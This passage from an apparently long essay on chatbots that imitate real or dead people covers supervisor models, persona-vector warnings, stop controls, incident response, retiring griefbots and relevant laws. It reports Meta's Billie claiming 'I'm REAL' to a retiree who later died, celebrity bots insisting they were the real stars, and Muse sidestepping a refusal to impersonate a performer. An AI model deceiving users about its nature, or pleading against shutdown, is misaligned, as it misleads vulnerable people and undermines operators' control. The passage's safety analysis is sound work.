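A supervising model reads the whole conversation, so it can detect when a simulated husband has been confirming his wife's fears for ten turns. It can also choose among several candidate replies, as in a tandem model, or hold an email until a person approves it. Supervision costs money and delays replies, and the supervisor needs examples of the source person's harmless rudeness so that it doesn't block similar replies.

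Persona vectors allow an even earlier warning, before the model has written a word. Lambert explains that projecting the activations at the last token of the prompt onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the reply will show that vector's trait. An operator with access to the activations could use this prediction to send only risky turns to the slower supervisor.

### Big sis Billie and the celebrity chatbots

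Two investigations by Reuters in August 2025 show what can happen without such checks. In 2023, Meta released Billie, a chatbot with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and the manner of an older sister. Meta deleted the character within a year but kept a variant, Big sis Billie, with a different face but the same opening line. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man, began exchanging messages with it. He had suffered a stroke and recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. The chatbot flirted with him and suggested meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city, and he died three days later.

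The conversation included a warning that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A small "AI" label stayed under the character's name, next to a blue check mark like the one Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Meta's internal standards, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet, so Billie's claim "I'm REAL" did not violate them.

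Billie was not an imitation of Jenner by then, but Meta's platforms also carried dozens of flirtatious chatbots that imitated Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars without their permission. KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, a republication of the second Reuters investigation, reports that the chatbots often insisted they were the real people and invited a test user to meet them. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, and her chatbots together had drawn more than 10 million interactions. Meta's rules prohibited direct impersonation, but a spokesman said that celebrity characters were acceptable if they were labeled as parody. Some had no label, and a label does little to prevent confusion when the chatbot insists it is the real person.

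The people the chatbots imitated were also at risk. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA pointed out that stalkers already endanger celebrities, and that a chatbot which looks and talks like a star could encourage them.

Meta deleted about a dozen of the celebrity chatbots shortly before the story appeared and declined to explain why. It also removed the passages in its standards that had allowed romantic role-play with children, calling those passages erroneous, and said it was revising the document. It did not change the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still inviting a reporter on dates.

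Likeness was still a problem in November 2026, when *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reported on Muse, Meta's newer chatbot. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* reported that Muse at first refused to impersonate the adult performer Vanniall in an intimate scene, but then played a character with nearly the same face, clothes and necklace. A likeness filter should therefore compare the character with the real person, whatever the character is called. Meta said that the app is for adults and that it doesn't block legal adult behaviour.

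### Labels, limits and a way to stop

The easiest improvement on Billie is a label that stays on the screen. The software, rather than the character, should also answer any sincere question about whether the chatbot is real or alive. This briefly breaks the illusion, but that seems a minor drawback. Wongbandue's daughter told Reuters that an honest answer would probably have deterred him.

Session limits address a different danger. They might have interrupted Adam Hourican, who talked to Ani for four or five hours a day, but probably not Wongbandue, whose whole conversation with Billie was about a thousand words long. A limit also works only if the next session starts afresh. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the influence of a chatbot's delusional messages faded over turns of conversation, not hours. If the software reloads the same text the next morning, the model continues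 from where it stopped. A reset erases the shared jokes as well as the fears, so the operator might keep a short summary that a supervisor has checked.

The user also needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the model. A button in the app should end the conversation without a closing message from the character, cancel notifications and halt any task in progress. The operator needs a similar control for each persona and each connected tool. The operator should regularly test both kinds of control by using them in the middle of a long reply and checking that nothing else is sent.

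When a user mentions suicide, seems to believe a threat or prepares to act on one, the software should stop speaking as the character and refer them to human help. Depending on the danger, this could be a crisis line in their country, a relative they named when they signed up, or a member of staff. Until somebody tests both, a plain notice is a safer choice than a warning in the character's voice. Some users might listen more readily to a simulated mother, but a message such as "ring your brother, I'm worried about you" still presents her as watching over her son, and that may be the belief that put him in danger.

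### A true likeness and a safe one

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot of a politician who argued that some races were unfit to vote. There is a strong case for letting the chatbot repeat that argument. If it presents him as a courteous moderate, visitors learn something false about him and about the people who elected him. Softening him also attributes to him statements he would have rejected, and it protects his reputation more than it protects the visitor. A living person who agreed to be imitated has a further reason to object to being made nicer, because she agreed to an imitation of herself as she is.

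The first reason for restraint is that a conversation differs from a book. The politician's speeches are fixed, and an editor can add an introduction, whereas a chatbot produces new arguments for whoever is asking and can aim them at a black pupil who has just given her name and school. Nobody wrote those arguments or can retract them. Even a harsh man might have stopped when he saw the child's face, which the chatbot can't see. The reply is also only a guess at what the politician would say, so an operator who defends it as faithful is claiming something no one can know.

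The two cases conflict less once opinions are separated from actions towards the user. Someone's recorded opinions are evidence of what he believed, but a letter threatening a business partner in 1911 is not evidence that he would have threatened this visitor. A faithful chatbot can therefore state ugly opinions without threatening the user, urging them to harm themselves or claiming to be outside their house. When the subject is dangerous, it can also stop speaking as the person and instead report what he said, with a link to the passage: "In a speech of 1904 he argued that…"

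Such a rule has real drawbacks. If a man's letters to his son were mostly threats, a chatbot can't imitate him faithfully for that son. The son may have good reasons for wanting to hear him, perhaps with a therapist present, but a service open to the public can't distinguish the son from someone the threats would seriously harm.

### What to do after an incident

If somebody may be in danger, a staff member contacts them first. Meanwhile, an engineer saves everything needed to rerun the reply and suspends any automatic deletion. Few people should have access to the saved data, since it may contain a frightened person's private messages.

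The operator then restricts the live system before anyone knows the cause. Blocking one subject or switching off an adapter is sometimes enough. If the chatbot threatened a named person, or gives the reply again in the first few repetitions, the operator should suspend the whole persona. The engineer reproduces the reply on a separate copy of the system so that the experiments don't reach other users.

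The operator can search the logs to find out who else received a similar reply. It should tell those users plainly, and not in the character's voice, that the statement was false or invented. It should also tell the source person or the heirs, and anyone the reply named, before they see a screenshot. Anyone the reply accused of something, such as a neighbour, may also need a written correction.

After correcting the cause, the engineer repeats the original exchange. Three hundred replies without a threat would put the upper bound on the rate of threats at about 1%. Varied questions can show whether the problem now appears elsewhere. The engineer also needs to repeat the tests of how closely the chatbot resembles the person, because a hurried fix can leave it bland for years.

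A short public account of what went wrong helps other builders. xAI at least named the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Meta explained less when it deleted its celebrity chatbots. Near misses are worth recording too. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents distinguishes hazards from incidents, in which harm has occurred, and OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classes the Billie case as an incident. The transcript would have been just as good a warning if Wongbandue had stayed home.

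### Retiring a simulation of the dead

Some simulations have to end even though nothing has gone wrong, for example because the company closes or the user has had enough. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska explore this through invented scenarios. In one that the University of Cambridge describes, a user comes to feel that a simulation of their grandmother disrespects her memory and wants to turn it off in a meaningful way, but the company offers no way to do so. In another, a parent secretly paid for a twenty-year subscription before dying. One of the adult children doesn't want the simulation and gets a stream of emails in the dead parent's voice, but the contract prevents them from stopping it.

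Their proposals include dignified ways of retiring a simulation, perhaps with a digital funeral or another ceremony that suits the family. They also recommend rules against using simulations for advertising or giving them an active presence on social media. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) addresses companion chatbots that a company discontinues, and combines research on grief with design methods to help users through the loss. It is still unclear whether a ceremony helps the bereaved or makes turning off a program feel like a second death.

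Each relative should be able to block messages to themselves without anyone else's agreement. A service that is closing should give notice, let users save their conversations, and then delete the adapter, the index of passages, the voice model and the saved summaries, since someone could use any of these to restart the imitation. The simulation should not plead to be kept running, even if such a plea is a likely continuation of the story. Meta did the opposite of properly retiring Billie when it removed the licensed face and left the character talking to users.

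### What the law requires

Laws on a person's likeness and laws on a chatbot's conduct are mostly separate, so complying with one set doesn't excuse breaking the other. For example, permission from a novelist's heirs to imitate the novelist doesn't excuse an operator whose chatbot mishandles a suicidal user.

| Law | Date | Mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on publicity and digital replicas | In force, with different dates and terms in each state | The likeness |
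| NO FAKES bill, US Congress | Reintroduced in April 2025 | The likeness, if it becomes law |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | What the chatbot says and discloses |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI |
| China's rules on human-like interaction services | In force since 15 July 2026 | What the service says and does |

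California's right of publicity prohibits using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with exceptions for work that is entirely new. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that Meta's celebrity chatbots didn't seem to qualify for them. Two California laws on digital replicas took effect on 1 January 2025. One makes certain contract terms unenforceable if they allow a replica of a performer without a reasonably specific description of its uses. The other requires consent for replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices, including simulated ones. The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right over realistic replicas of a person's voice or appearance. All of these fit a chatbot that talks aloud or has a face better than one that imitates a writing style in text.

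In the EU, data protection law doesn't cover the dead, as *The Making of Digital Ghosts* notes, although member states can pass their own rules. A dead person's messages also contain information about living people, and the law still protects those people.

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which would include most griefbots. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the disclosure at least every three hours and take measures against sexual content. Operators must report to the state annually from 1 July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue. According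 to Horwitz, New York requires a notice to all users that the chatbot is artificial, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours.

The EU AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires labels on deepfakes, which include realistic images, audio and video but not text. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban could conceivably apply to a chatbot like Billie, but a regulator would have to prove more than that a reply was frightening or false.

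China's rules come closest to regulating the conversation itself. The draft published for consultation in December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy exit, and a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. It would also have prohibited services from simulating an elderly user's relatives, which could determine whether a griefbot for widows is lawful there. Consultation drafts change, so a builder has to check each of these points against the final text.
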